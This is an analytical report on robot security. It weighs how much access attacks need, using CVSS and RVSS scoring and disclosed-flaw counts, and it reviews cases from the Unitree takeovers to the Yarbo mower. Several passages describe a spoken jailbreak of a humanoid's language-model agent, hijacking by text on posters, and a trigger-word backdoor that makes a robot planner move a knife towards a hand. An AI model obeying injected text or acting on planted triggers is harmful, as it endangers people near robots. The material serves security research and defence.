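The number of deaths depends least on the number of robots when weapons are involved. Perlo and colleagues include detonating explosives among the tasks that a jailbroken robot might perform. The robot would carry or trigger the charge, and the number of people killed would depend on the size of the charge and how many people were nearby. For an attacker without explosives, obtaining them may be harder than jailbreaking the robot. Authorised users of armed robots already have the means to kill and don't need to break into them.

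## What access does an attack need, and how is it measured?

An attacker who commanded 10,000 slow robots might injure enough people to pass California's threshold for a catastrophe, but would first have to gain access to them all. If the attack requires touching each robot, one person visiting ten a day would need almost three years and would have to go unnoticed the whole time. Someone who controls the maker's update service would not need to visit any of them.

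An access requirement describes a particular attack rather than a robot as a whole. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, points out that a single robot can combine cameras, microphones, radios, a cloud connection and motors. The same robot may therefore be open to several attacks that require different kinds of access, and a locked door stops only some of them.

### From touch to the update service

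The table puts six levels of access in order, roughly from the closest to the most remote. The entries describe typical cases.

| Access | Who plausibly has it | Cost in travel and exposure | Robots it typically opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Touching the robot | Owners, relatives, cleaners, repairers, thieves | A visit to each robot, perhaps in front of witnesses or its own cameras | One |
| Being heard or seen by it | Visitors and passers-by | A visit, although a sign or loudspeaker can stay behind | One, or the few in the room |
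| Radio range | Neighbours, someone in a parked car | A trip to the area, often out of sight | Those within some tens of metres |
| The same local network | Anyone with the Wi-Fi password, or with control of an infected computer on the network | A visit, or none if a computer there is already infected | The vulnerable robots at one site |
| A cloud account | The account holder, an operator's staff, a former partner, a password thief | No travel, but the provider may keep logs | One household's robots, or an operator's whole fleet |
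| The maker's update service | A few of the maker's staff, and intruders who get that far | No travel, but a difficult break-in or a job at the company | Every robot that accepts the update |

How many people can touch a robot depends mostly on where it works. A surgical robot is kept behind several doors, while a delivery robot travels among strangers on the pavement. An attacker may also have handled the robot years before the attack, as a factory worker or previous owner.

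Speaking to a robot can be enough for a black-box attack, the kind that Huang and colleagues call the most practical and common. Showing it text can also work. *Not What You Asked For*, a May 2026 paper that Vulners lists, concerns printed text that misleads the models some household robots use to recognise objects. A broadcast can carry speech into thousands of rooms at once. In 2017 a Burger King television advert included a question that woke viewers' Google Home speakers. A robot that obeyed any voice would be open to the same trick, even if the attacker were nowhere near it.

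Walls stop a passer-by from speaking to a robot but often let radio signals through. *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack on Unitree's G1 humanoid that starts over Bluetooth. The attacker has to be nearby but can stay outside the building.

Attackers sometimes have to visit the site to get local-network access. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) describes a robot dog for armed forces that anyone on its own Wi-Fi could steer without a login. But an infected hospital laptop can give a criminal on another continent the same network access as a nurse.

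If a server fails to check who owns which robot, one cloud account can give access to thousands of them. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer building a custom remote control for DJI robot vacuums, accidentally gained access to 6,700 of them around the world.

The update service usually reaches the most robots because makers need it to repair those they have already sold. Unitree promised customers in September 2025 that it would send out security fixes as updates, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*. An attacker who took over such a service could send out malicious updates instead. Makers can make this harder by having robots reject any update that lacks a digital signature and by keeping the signing key off the server, so that an intruder has to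 break into two places.

### Putting a number on access

Security researchers usually describe access with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. FIRST, the US non-profit organisation that owns it, builds the main score in version 3.1 from two parts. Impact covers what a successful attacker can do to the system and its data, and exploitability covers how easily the attacker can do it:

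$$\text{Exploitability} = 8.22 \times V \times C \times P \times U$$

$V$ is the attack vector, the part that describes access. $C$ is complexity, weighted 0.77 if the attack works reliably and 0.44 if it depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. $P$ is the privileges the attacker needs beforehand, weighted 0.85 for none, 0.62 for an ordinary user's and 0.27 for an administrator's. $U$ is user interaction, weighted 0.85 if nobody else has to act and 0.62 if somebody does, for example by installing a program.

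The attack vector has four possible values:

- **Network (0.85):** the attacker can work from beyond the robot's immediate network, possibly from anywhere on the internet.
- **Adjacent (0.62):** the attacker must share a limited connection with the robot, such as Bluetooth, Wi-Fi or a private network.
- **Local (0.55):** the attack works through commands or files on the machine itself, not through a service that listens to the network.
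- **Physical (0.20):** the attacker must touch or manipulate the machine.

Take a flaw that works every time, needs no login and no help from a user, and gives complete control of a robot's software. Its exploitability is $8.22 \times V \times 0.77 \times 0.85 \times 0.85$, or about $4.57V$. Complete control means high impact on the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the system, each with a weight of 0.56:

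$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times [1 - (1 - 0.56)^3] \approx 5.9$$

The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place. Only the vector changes from row to row:

| Vector | Exploitability | Impact | Score | FIRST's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 3.9 | 5.9 | 9.8 | Critical |
| Adjacent | 2.8 | 5.9 | 8.8 | High |
| Local | 2.5 | 5.9 | 8.4 | High |
| Physical | 0.9 | 5.9 | 6.8 | Medium |

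The numbers in the second row are the same as those for a real flaw in the G1. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-76639*, an entry on a Croatian security site, lists them for an attacker on an adjacent network.

FIRST gives remote attacks a higher weight because it assumes that more people can carry them out, but the weights are not probabilities or estimates of how many people can. A committee sorted real flaws into severity groups, then worked with the accountancy firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until it roughly reproduced that ranking. The network weight is only 4.25 times the physical one, although perhaps twenty people can touch a given household robot and billions are on the internet.

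The score also leaves out how many robots an attack can reach. FIRST lists the number of customers affected, and any threat to life, among the factors users have to consider separately. This matters most for the update service. Suppose an attack on it works over the internet but requires an administrator's login. Because the flaw would damage another system under separate control, the login requirement has a weight of 0.5, and exploitability comes to about 2.3. The Bluetooth attack in the second row scores 2.8, although it takes over only one or two robots. Both numbers are reasonable measures of ease, but someone who repaired flaws strictly in that order would fix the update service last, even though an attack on it could affect the whole fleet.

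The formula also leaves out technical knowledge, because FIRST tells scorers to assume that the attacker already knows the system's weaknesses. That assumption used to be pessimistic, but in March 2026 the robot-security company Alias Robotics published tests of an AI hacking agent that received only a product's name and access to the robot. IOActive (2026), a security firm with a contributor to that work, concluded that the need for specialist knowledge "no longer exists" as a barrier. IOActive sells security testing, so it has a reason to put this strongly. If its conclusion is even partly right, the need for access is now a larger share of what hinders an attacker.

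### "Local" does not mean nearby

In CVSS, an attacker can count as "local" if they log in to the robot's computer from another country, or if they email the owner a malicious file and wait for the owner to open it. A reader who sees "local" beside a robot flaw will probably assume, wrongly, that the attacker must be in the room.

Some of the confusion comes from changes in how the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) defines "local". CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the reporting of software flaws, lists the definition from every version on its reference page *Attack Vector*. In the first version, "local" covered anyone with either physical access or a login. Version 3.0 moved physical access into its own category but kept the name "local" for the rest.

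The other labels are also poor guides to distance. Someone on a private network can count as "adjacent" from hundreds of kilometres away, while FIRST tells scorers to use "network" even for a flaw that an attacker can use only from inside a company's internal network. An outsider might therefore have to break into a warehouse's systems before they could use a "network" flaw in one of its robots.

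Speech fits none of the four values well. A spoken jailbreak does not require touch, so it isn't "physical", and a voice is not a network connection, so it isn't "adjacent". "Local" is perhaps the least bad choice. An analyst could reasonably defend more than one label for Robey and colleagues' 2024 jailbreak of a robot dog, but not "physical".

### A scoring system for robots

In *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities*, Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues (2018) objected to the low weight for touch because many robots, unlike a server in a locked room, work where anyone can walk up to them. Their Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS) gives touch a weight of 0.62 if the robot is in a public place such as an airport, 0.4 if only staff can get near it, and 0.2 if it works in isolation. Moving the touch-only flaw from the worked example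 to a robot in an airport raises its exploitability from 0.9 to 2.8, the same as for a Bluetooth attack.

RVSS also counts physical safety in its impact score. A flaw that could hurt people gains $6.42 \times 1.2 \times 0.35 \approx 2.7$ points, and one that could damage only the surroundings gains about 1.2. RVSS multiplies the exploitability score by 1.5 for flaws older than three years, because the researchers wanted to penalise makers who left them unrepaired.

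RVSS can score a flaw lower than CVSS does. The researchers rescored a flaw in small educational robots from the company Robotis, and its score fell from 9.1 under CVSS to 7.7 under RVSS. An attacker would typically need to be on the same network, and someone would first have to fit the robot with a wireless adapter. The robots were also in homes and too weak to do much harm.

For a robot that can injure people, though, RVSS nearly stops measuring access. The touch-only flaw in the worked example, if it is new and could hurt someone, scores 9.5 on an isolated robot. In an airport the sum is 11.4, which the system cuts to its maximum of 10, and the same flaw over the internet also scores 10. A buyer who sees only the total cannot tell whether the attacker needs a plane ticket. (The paper has some rough edges as well. It gives two different weights for a robot's internal network, and at one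 point it describes "local" as a network inside an organisation.)

The nearest thing to a successor is an addition to CVSS itself. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), a maker can state whether a flaw could injure people, but this is optional and does not change the score. A robot's user can also record a danger to people when assessing their own site, and this does change the score. FIRST takes its injury categories from IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard in which "catastrophic" means multiple loss of life, so two deaths would be enough. The safety value applies to anything from one major injury upwards, so a flaw that could break one person's hip can get the same value as one that could kill fifty people.

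### What 1,134 disclosed flaws show

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has links to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a database of publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and related AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the group's first analysis, which uses data up to 16 November. The group assessed 1,134 records. In 897 of them (79%), an attacker could exploit the weakness over a network or from nearby, and only 8 required physical contact.

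If the group sorted its records by CVSS vector, as these categories suggest, most of the remaining 229 are probably "local" in the technical sense, which does not necessarily require an attacker to be beside the machine. The 897 include both flaws that work from Bluetooth range and flaws that work from anywhere, a difference that matters a great deal for the risk of mass casualties.

The figures for robots alone are more useful. The group counted 255 robot-specific records, less than a quarter of the larger set.

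| Robot-specific records | Number | Share of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploitable over a network with no login or user action | 167 | 65.5% |
| With confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
| Judged able to have serious physical safety effects | 81 | 31.8% |

The totals in the first and last rows are not enough to work out how many flaws let a distant stranger hurt someone. Since 167 and 81 add up to 248, fewer than the total of 255, there might be no overlap at all, or all 81 might be among the 167. If the two properties were unrelated, about 53 flaws would have both. The "network" label may also include flaws that an attacker can use only from inside an organisation, for the reason given earlier.

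The group found confirmed fixes for 90% of the flaws in AI software, but for only half of those in robots. Robot makers may be slower to repair their products. They may also announce repairs less often, and in a database of public information an unannounced repair would look the same as no repair.

These records count flaws that people found and disclosed, not attacks. Researchers choose what to look for, and remote flaws get higher scores and often larger rewards than flaws that require physical access. This may partly explain why so few of the recorded flaws require physical access. Each flaw also counts once, whether it affects a dozen laboratory robots or a million vacuums.

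The safety rating is the group's own judgement, and the group stresses that it has not proved physical harm in these cases. The group also has commercial ties to VicOne, a firm that sells robot security and helped to build the database. A description of the group's robot-hacking event on CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, names researchers from a VicOne laboratory as the organisers. In *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions*, VicOne calls the group "vendor-neutral". These ties don't make the count of 81 wrong, but an independent team should repeat the rating before anyone relies on it.

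Even with these limits, disclosed flaws that require physical contact are rare, at 8 of 1,134 records. The access needed to attack two laboratory robots in 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what attackers need in general.

### How far an access requirement limits the danger

An access requirement narrows the set of possible attackers, but it can limit how many robots they reach only if they need the access separately for each one. One researcher extracted a digital certificate from a Shark vacuum he owned and used it to command a second one. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., the same certificate could send commands to other Shark vacuums in that cloud region. An attacker would have needed physical access to one vacuum, which could have been their own. The number of robots an attacker must physically access is therefore a much better indicator of reach than whether the attack begins with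 physical access.

Likelihood and reach can pull in opposite directions. Let $A$ be the number of people who have the necessary access, $w$ the chance that any one of them carries out an attack in a given year, and $R$ the reach of each attack. The expected number of robots under hostile control each year is then

$$A \times w \times R$$

Suppose there are 100,000 household robots, a different 20 people can touch each one, and $w$, the chance that a person with access attacks in a given year, is one in a million. That makes two million potential attackers and an average of two attacks a year, each on a single robot. Now suppose that 50 people can issue an update to all 100,000 robots, with the same $w$. They would carry out an average of one attack every 20,000 years, but because each attack would compromise all 100,000 robots, the average would be five robots a year.

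The averages are close, but only the second kind of attack could take over thousands of household robots at once. The numbers are invented, and $w$ is unlikely to be the same for both groups. A company can vet its 50 employees, but a foreign intelligence service might spend years trying to get an agent hired there.

Neither $A$ nor $R$ measures the harm one robot can do to one person. In the worked CVSS example, the impact score was 5.9 in every row because the attacker gains the same control of the same machine. Boiling water causes the same burn whether the command is sent from inside the home or from another country. Access can affect the chance of an injury, since an attacker in the room can choose when to act, but a remote attacker with access to the robot's cameras may be able to do that too.

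Limiting each attacker to one robot therefore comes close to ruling out mass casualties from slow household robots. The limit is much less reassuring for heavy vehicles or inspection robots at chemical plants, because one of these machines may be enough to cause mass casualties.

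## Have attacks since 2024 still needed someone near the robot?

Some attacks since 2024 have needed someone near the robot, but several of the most far-reaching have not. Robey and colleagues counted the need for physical access as a barrier in 2024. Since then, people have taken over humanoids from Bluetooth range, robot vacuums through their makers' servers and, from another country, a yard robot that weighs about 90 kg. Few of them had to touch the robot. All were security researchers except one owner, who did it by accident, so these cases are evidence of what attackers could do, but not of how often criminals try.

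### Humanoids within Bluetooth range

On 27 August 2026 the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take over the G1 EDU, a variant of Unitree's G1 humanoid. One works if the attacker is on the same network as the robot. The other starts over Bluetooth, so the attacker has to be nearby but doesn't need the owner's help.

The Bluetooth attack also required a secret key for the particular robot, which an attacker could get remotely. According to The Hacker News, Unitree's cloud service gave that key to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking who owned the robot. Unitree added an ownership check to its servers in July 2026. An attacker now needs either an account tied to the target robot, such as its owner's, or a key obtained before the fix.

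Changing the servers protected every G1 EDU at once, but fixing the flaws in the robot itself requires new firmware, which protects only the robots that have it installed. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Unitree released a version on 1 September that reportedly blocks the attack, though Laflamme had not checked it.

The Russian magazine Xakep adds that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. Each time, Laflamme gained access to the computer that controls the G1's motors, camera and speakers, without having to persuade a language model.

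A hijacked G1 could also attack the next one in Bluetooth range by itself. Laflamme tested this on only two robots in one room. How far such an attack would spread depends on $r$, the average number of further robots that each hijacked robot takes over. If $r$ is below 1, one takeover leads to an expected total of

$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

hijacked robots. That is two robots if $r = 0.5$ and ten if $r = 0.9$. If $r$ is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the attack can keep spreading until it runs out of robots within range. A G1 that is the only one on its street has an $r$ of about zero. In a warehouse with dozens of them $r$ could easily exceed 1, although the outbreak would end at the edge of the site unless someone moved an infected robot. Laflamme's test proves that the attack can pass between robots, but says little about $r$ among the robots in use.

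This was the second such attack on Unitree in a year. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a Bluetooth takeover. IEEE Spectrum reported that it affected two of the company's robot dogs and two of its humanoids and could spread to other robots. Both attacks used the feature that connects a new robot to Wi-Fi. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) explains that the earlier attack worked partly because every unit contained the same encryption keys. An attacker who learned the keys from one robot could use them on any other, but still had to get near it.

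An attacker can easily get near a robot that works in public. ZME Science's *Cybersecurity Experts Say These Humanoid Robots Secretly Send Data to China* notes that Nottinghamshire Police in England was already testing a Unitree Go2, one of the affected robot dogs. A police robot routinely operates within Bluetooth range of people of interest to the police.

### A sentence to a humanoid, and a flaw in the cloud

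At GEEKCon, a security event in Shanghai, the research group DARKNAVY took over a Unitree humanoid by talking to it. Team members Qu, Xu and Xiao describe the attack in *Skynet Starter Kit*, their account for the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Germany. They report that a single spoken or typed sentence was enough to jailbreak the robot's language-model agent, through which they gained full control of the robot's computer.

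That second step matters more than the jailbreak because it took DARKNAVY from the agent into the computer it runs on, where an intruder isn't limited to the planner's list of functions. The team also unlocked movements that Unitree had disabled on cheaper models.

The voice attack alone needs a person or loudspeaker close enough for the robot to hear. But combined with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, it gave the team a way to take complete control of any Unitree robot connected to the internet, including its live camera and speaker. In the summary published with the recording, Qu and colleagues make the narrower claim that this works on any connected G1. The difference could be large, because Unitree also sells robot dogs.

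Being offline did not necessarily protect a robot either. According to OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks*, the hijacked robot used short-range wireless signals to infect a second, offline robot, taking the place of a nearby human attacker.

Qu and colleagues give no date for a fix. In July 2026, Unitree fixed a flaw in its cloud service by adding an ownership check, but this may not be the flaw DARKNAVY used.

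This is the clearest case against the 2024 premise. The attack included a jailbreak, targeted a humanoid and, by the team's account, could be launched from anywhere. But the breadth of that claim rests on the team's own analysis, because taking over every connected robot to prove it would have been a crime.

### Vacuums in other people's homes

A robot vacuum is a much weaker machine, but far more people own one. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 found that he could use the certificate from one Shark vacuum to command others in the same cloud region. On models with the hardware, an attacker could also watch the live camera and read the stored map of the home and the Wi-Fi password.

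To gauge the flaw's reach, tokay0 watched one cloud region for 24 hours. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 million serial numbers appeared and that about 674,000 devices responded to a command probe. Those devices gave the kind of reply associated with the vulnerable command feature, but tokay0 took over only his own. The 674,000 figure excludes other regions and vacuums that were offline that day.

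Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that tokay0 told the maker, SharkNinja, about the flaw on 1 March and that it was still open after he had published the method. SharkNinja closed it on 20 July, nearly five months after his report, by changing permissions in the cloud, so owners did not have to install anything. The company told the review site Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the problem (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026).

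Sammy Azdoufal accidentally gained access to other people's DJI vacuums in a similar way. He extracted the token that proved he owned his vacuum, and DJI's servers gave him an owner's access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could reach live cameras, microphones and floor plans of strangers' homes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*). DJI fixed the flaw after he reported it, according to IAPP's *What an accidental hack of robot vacuums can teach us*.

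Neither attack involved language control. The damage they could do was mostly to privacy, which is serious for a household but far from mass casualties. If an attacker had commanded all 674,000 Shark devices, about one in 13,500 would have had to kill someone for the attack to cause 50 deaths.

### A yard robot with blades

Yarbo's yard robots mow lawns and clear snow. In May 2026 Makris, the researcher who had also worked on the Unitree flaws, reported that the robots shared an administrator password. Each update restored the original password, so owners could not permanently change it, according to SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers*. Makris, who was in Germany, could reach every active robot.

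Counts of the robots differ. Fox News' *Robot mower flaw could open home network* gives roughly 6,000 affected robots, while TechRadar's *Attack of the AI lawnmowers* describes a live map of more than 11,000 devices, in a business that spans over 30 countries. The figures may count different things, since one is for robots and the other for devices.

Sean Hollister, a reporter for The Verge, volunteered to test what a remote attacker could do with a robot lawnmower. In Landymore's *Hacker Takes Over Robot Lawnmower, Runs Over Innocent Man*, Hollister describes lying in the dirt as the 200-pound mower came towards him and began to climb onto him. The test was staged, but the attacker controlled a real mower from far away. According to TechRadar, hackers could theoretically also switch on the blades remotely.

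Yarbo accepted that the core findings were accurate, and its co-founder admitted that the company's first response had not reflected how serious the findings were. Yarbo later announced that it had made the key security improvements. The fixes required an update to the robots as well as changes to the cloud service.

The attack did not use a language model, so it is not evidence that jailbreaks work from a distance. It is still relevant to the question of access, because an attacker on another continent could command thousands of machines that can injure people, and the only credential needed was a password that came with the product.

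### A robot dog on a mobile network

Armed forces and security teams use Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a rugged robot dog. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, has published two advisories about it, each describing three flaws.

The newer one, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), appeared in July and includes the missing login that lets anyone on the robot's own Wi-Fi steer it. Another flaw lets an attacker on the local network disconnect the legitimate operator and keep them from regaining control. The operator's tablet could then stop working, which would undermine the common reassurance that a human is standing by to stop the robot.

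The older advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), is a better test of whether an attacker has to be nearby. It covers a flaw that lets an attacker impersonate the control tablet and take full control of the robot. INCIBE rates the flaw 9.2 out of 10 for severity, labels it exploitable over a network, and says people can connect to the robot remotely by Wi-Fi or the 4G mobile network. An attack over 4G might work from very far away, but the attacker first has to capture genuine traffic between the robot and its controller, and the advisory describes no actual long-distance takeover. The flaw may show that attackers don't need to be nearby, but it is weaker evidence than Yarbo.

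The same advisory shows why access labels need checking, because two of them appear to have been swapped. One flaw requires the attacker to plug a device into a port on the robot, and INCIBE labels it "adjacent". Another reveals the robot's Wi-Fi credentials, and INCIBE labels it "physical".

Neither advisory reports a solution, and INCIBE marks none of the six flaws as exploited. None of them involves language control.

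### Signs that a robot reads

An attacker can also put text where a robot will see it, which requires no network access. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes how researchers used text in a system's surroundings to hijack its decisions without hacking its software. Self-driving cars, drones and other robots with cameras may be vulnerable.

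This attack is possible only because of language control. An older robot that could not read would treat a sign as a flat object and drive around it. A model that processes text has to distinguish information about the world from instructions to follow, and an attacker can exploit its mistakes.

The text must be visible to the robot's camera, but the attacker doesn't have to be there at the time. Someone can put up a poster on Monday and be in another city when a delivery robot reads it on Thursday. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a robot-safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, cite trials on real robots in which text on posters and bags worked under varied lighting and from different distances and angles.

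If 500 vulnerable robots pass a sign every day, it could affect 500 a day, but only one after another. People might notice the first few accidents and take the sign down. The attacker also cannot change the words once they are printed, or choose when a particular robot reads them. A sign is therefore poorly suited to attacking a whole fleet at once, although a single misled car at a junction could kill several people.

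No simple software update can fix this, because a robot that ignored all text could not find a flat number or obey a warning notice. Developers can instead keep the model from treating text in the scene as an order, or check its plan against limits that no sign can change.

### Tampering before the robot arrives

In October 2026 a report from IROS, a major robotics conference, attracted attention because a robot had used a toy knife on a toy hand. Popular Science ran the most alarming headline, *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*.

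In *MuTRAP*, a 2025 study from Binghamton University in New York, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. They asked a robot arm on a wheeled base to serve an apple and included a trigger word in the request. The robot found the apple and put it on the cutting board as usual, then picked up the knife and moved it towards a hand.

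Many robots send their requests to a large language model on a central server. A developer can adapt that model to a task such as kitchen work by training a small set of additional numbers and leaving the model itself unchanged. Al Nahian and colleagues assume an unusual form of access, in which the attacker either supplies the data for this extra training or can get into the facilities where it happens. The attacker cannot access the robot's hardware or alter the central model.

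So the tampering needs no one near the robot and may take place months before anyone buys it. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that robotics companies that do not train their own models may rely on a third party to train them, which is a plausible route for the tampering.

Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the backdoor. Across seven language models, the planner produced the harmful plan in at least 97% of cases with a trigger and behaved properly in at least 99% of cases without one. The team also made accidental triggering rare. When they chose ten triggers by older methods, an unrelated word in the same position set off the harmful behaviour up to 71.6% of the time, which an owner would notice quickly. Their own method reduced this to 2.5%.

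These percentages describe plans in text, produced by fairly small models with at most 8 billion parameters. The test on a physical robot was a demonstration and gave no success rate. The attack also has a second access requirement, since someone has to get the trigger into the robot's instructions. An attacker who can do that by voice or text has roughly the access needed for a jailbreak. If the trigger were an everyday word, owners would set off the attack themselves, but testers would also be more likely to find it.

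Every robot that uses the tampered training would contain the backdoor, so an attack could affect many robots. Activating all the backdoors at once is harder, unless the attacker can also send instructions to the whole fleet.

A trigger can also be an object. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) tested industrial arms whose control network had learned from poisoned training examples. When a common workshop object was in view, the arm dropped the screw or reel of solder wire it was lifting, in as many as ten out of ten trials on one robot. Without such an object in view, the arms still did their normal work well, succeeding in up to ten out of ten trials. A network that can learn to drop a screw on cue could perhaps learn to drop something heavier.

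The Binghamton team has also proposed a defence in which a second language model reviews each step of the robot's plan in light of the earlier ones. For example, throwing away a cardboard box is harmless unless the robot has just put someone's medication in it. Shiqi Zhang, another of the researchers, calls the system "reasonably accurate", but a kitchen robot could injure someone if the system missed a dangerous step.

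### Do AI systems lower the skill that remote attacks require?

Software that helps people find security flaws will probably benefit remote attackers most. It can help someone find a flaw in a cloud service, but an attack over Bluetooth would still require someone to be near the robot.

Azdoufal wanted to steer his vacuum with a PlayStation controller, so he used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers. He ended up with access to nearly 7,000 homes. Lichtenberg argues that such tools make it easier for people with less technical knowledge to find and exploit flaws. Azdoufal's case is weak evidence for this, because he is a software engineer and might have managed without help. It is better evidence that AI saves time.

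The stronger evidence comes from systems that act more independently, such as Alias Robotics' hacking agent. In December the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network without human help. An attacker would look for a robot maker's update service on the maker's company network, although this test did not target a robot.

AI agents can also use a robot that an attacker has already taken over. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran one on a Unitree G1, and according to ZME Science, it scanned for weaknesses on its own and prepared attacks. A hijacked humanoid in an office could therefore give a distant attacker access to networks and radios inside the building whose signals do not reach the street.

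The same tools help defenders, and in one respect may help them more. Unitree, SharkNinja and DJI all made a similar mistake, in which a server accepted a valid identity without checking which robots it should control. This doesn't cause a crash, so older automated tools can easily miss it. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that on 2 December Anthropic showed its Claude models finding mistakes of this general type, where software does the wrong thing without crashing. Given the source code but no hints, the models found 11 of 21 known historical bugs. A robot maker has the code for its own cloud service and an outsider usually doesn't, so the maker has an advantage if it checks that code.

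### Wide reach and dangerous machines

The table compares the main cases. "Reachable" means robots that an attacker could have commanded or affected, not robots that anyone hacked.

| Target | Access needed | Robots reachable | Worst action shown or described | Language control used? | Fixed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 (Bluetooth attack) | Bluetooth range and, at first, any Unitree account | Those in range; spread tested on two | Full control of the movement computer | No | Cloud in July; firmware in September, not checked by Laflamme |
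| Unitree humanoids (DARKNAVY) | Voice or text; internet with the cloud flaw | Any connected G1, by the team's account | Full control, live camera | Yes | No date given |
| Shark vacuums | One vacuum in hand, then internet | About 674,000 gave a relevant reply in one region | Control of a second vacuum, live camera | No | Yes, July 2026 |
| DJI Romo vacuums | One vacuum in hand, then internet | Nearly 7,000 | Cameras, microphones, floor plans | No | Yes |
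| Yarbo yard robots | Internet and a shared password | About 6,000 robots, or 11,000 devices | Mower driven onto a reporter | No | Yes, according to Yarbo |
| Vision 60, 2025 (tablet impersonation) | Wi-Fi or possibly 4G, with captured traffic | No count given | Full control | No | None reported |
| Vision 60, 2026 | The robot's Wi-Fi or local network | Those on that network | Steering, locking out the operator | No | None reported |
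| Robots that read signs | Text in the camera's view | Each robot that passes | Hijacked decisions | Yes | No general fix |
| Binghamton kitchen robot | Training data or facilities, plus a trigger | Robots sharing the tampered training | Toy knife used on a toy hand | Yes | Proposed check |

A cloud flaw in robot vacuums gave attackers by far the widest reach, but vacuums can do little physical damage. Researchers have mostly taken over the more capable robots from nearby. This apparent pattern would be reassuring if it always held, because attackers could then control either many robots or dangerous ones, but not both.

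Yarbo breaks the rule most clearly. With the illustrative values used earlier for slow robots, each robot within an attack's reach contributes 0.005 expected deaths or serious injuries. That gives 30 for 6,000 yard robots and 55 for 11,000, on either side of the 50 in California's SB 53. The values were not made for mowers. Blades would raise the toll, and lawns with nobody on them would lower it. Even so, a product already on sale had roughly the combination of reach and physical danger that the 2024 argument treated as remote. (The law itself would probably not apply, since no frontier model was involved.)

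DARKNAVY's attack is the second exception. If it had reached all of the roughly 4,200 humanoids Unitree shipped in 2025, the same values would give 21 deaths and serious injuries. That is below the threshold only because there were so few humanoids.

Much of the pattern comes from sales, since robot vacuums outsell Unitree's humanoids by thousands to one. A flaw that exposed every customer's robot would reach far more vacuums than humanoids even if the makers of both were equally careless. The small reach of attacks on humanoids is therefore poor evidence that their makers run safer cloud services, and Unitree's missing ownership check suggests that at least one did not. The pattern also depends on which robots researchers test, and they tend to test ones they can afford to buy.

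If humanoids begin to sell in the hundreds of thousands, a flaw like Shark's in a humanoid maker's cloud would give an attacker control of many strong robots. The maker could fix the flaw for every customer in one afternoon, but it might wait five months before doing so.

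## Who can misuse a robot without breaking in?

Owners, makers and governments can misuse robots without breaking in, because the need to gain access is an obstacle only for outsiders. Fixing every flaw that researchers have found since 2024 would not change an owner's access, since a robot is supposed to obey its owner.

The robot's model may still refuse an insider's instruction, or an employee or soldier may refuse an insider's order. A refusal gives less protection when the insider can easily do without the model or person that refused.

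### Owners and armed robots

Makers design a robot's physical protection mainly against people who have brief access to it. Boston Dynamics' *Spot and Site Hub Security White Paper* (2024) says the company took this approach with its robot dog, Spot, and warns that someone with unlimited time alone with a stolen Spot might find new ways to get at the data on board. An owner has the same unlimited time with the robot without having to steal it.

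The remaining barriers are price, skill and the model's refusals. The price is modest, since the Unitree Go2 robot dog cost as little as $3,500 in 2024. The skill required hasn't stopped people from arming robot dogs. A video that spread in 2022 showed a Russian entrepreneur's robot dog firing a submachine gun from its back. In 2024 the American company Throwflame put a flamethrower on a robot dog and sold it for $9,420. The same year, Chinese soldiers exhibited a robot dog with a rifle at a joint exercise in Cambodia.

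Unitree, Boston Dynamics and four other makers promised in October 2022 not to arm their general-purpose robots or support customers who did. But they have little control over what customers attach to a robot after the sale.

Armed commercial drones have done far more harm than armed robot dogs. Islamic State fighters dropped grenades from small commercial drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. In 2018, attackers flew two commercial drones carrying explosives towards a military parade in Caracas that Venezuela's president was attending.

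As far as public accounts show, none of these machines used a language model. An owner whose robot refuses a harmful request can steer it by remote control instead, which is often easier than jailbreaking it. Better refusals therefore do little to stop someone who is willing to steer the robot themselves.

In one case that did involve language control, around the start of 2025, a hobbyist known as STS 3D connected a motorised rifle mount to an OpenAI model and filmed it aiming and firing in response to spoken requests. OpenAI cut off his access for breaking its rules. A joystick would have aimed the rifle just as well as voice control.

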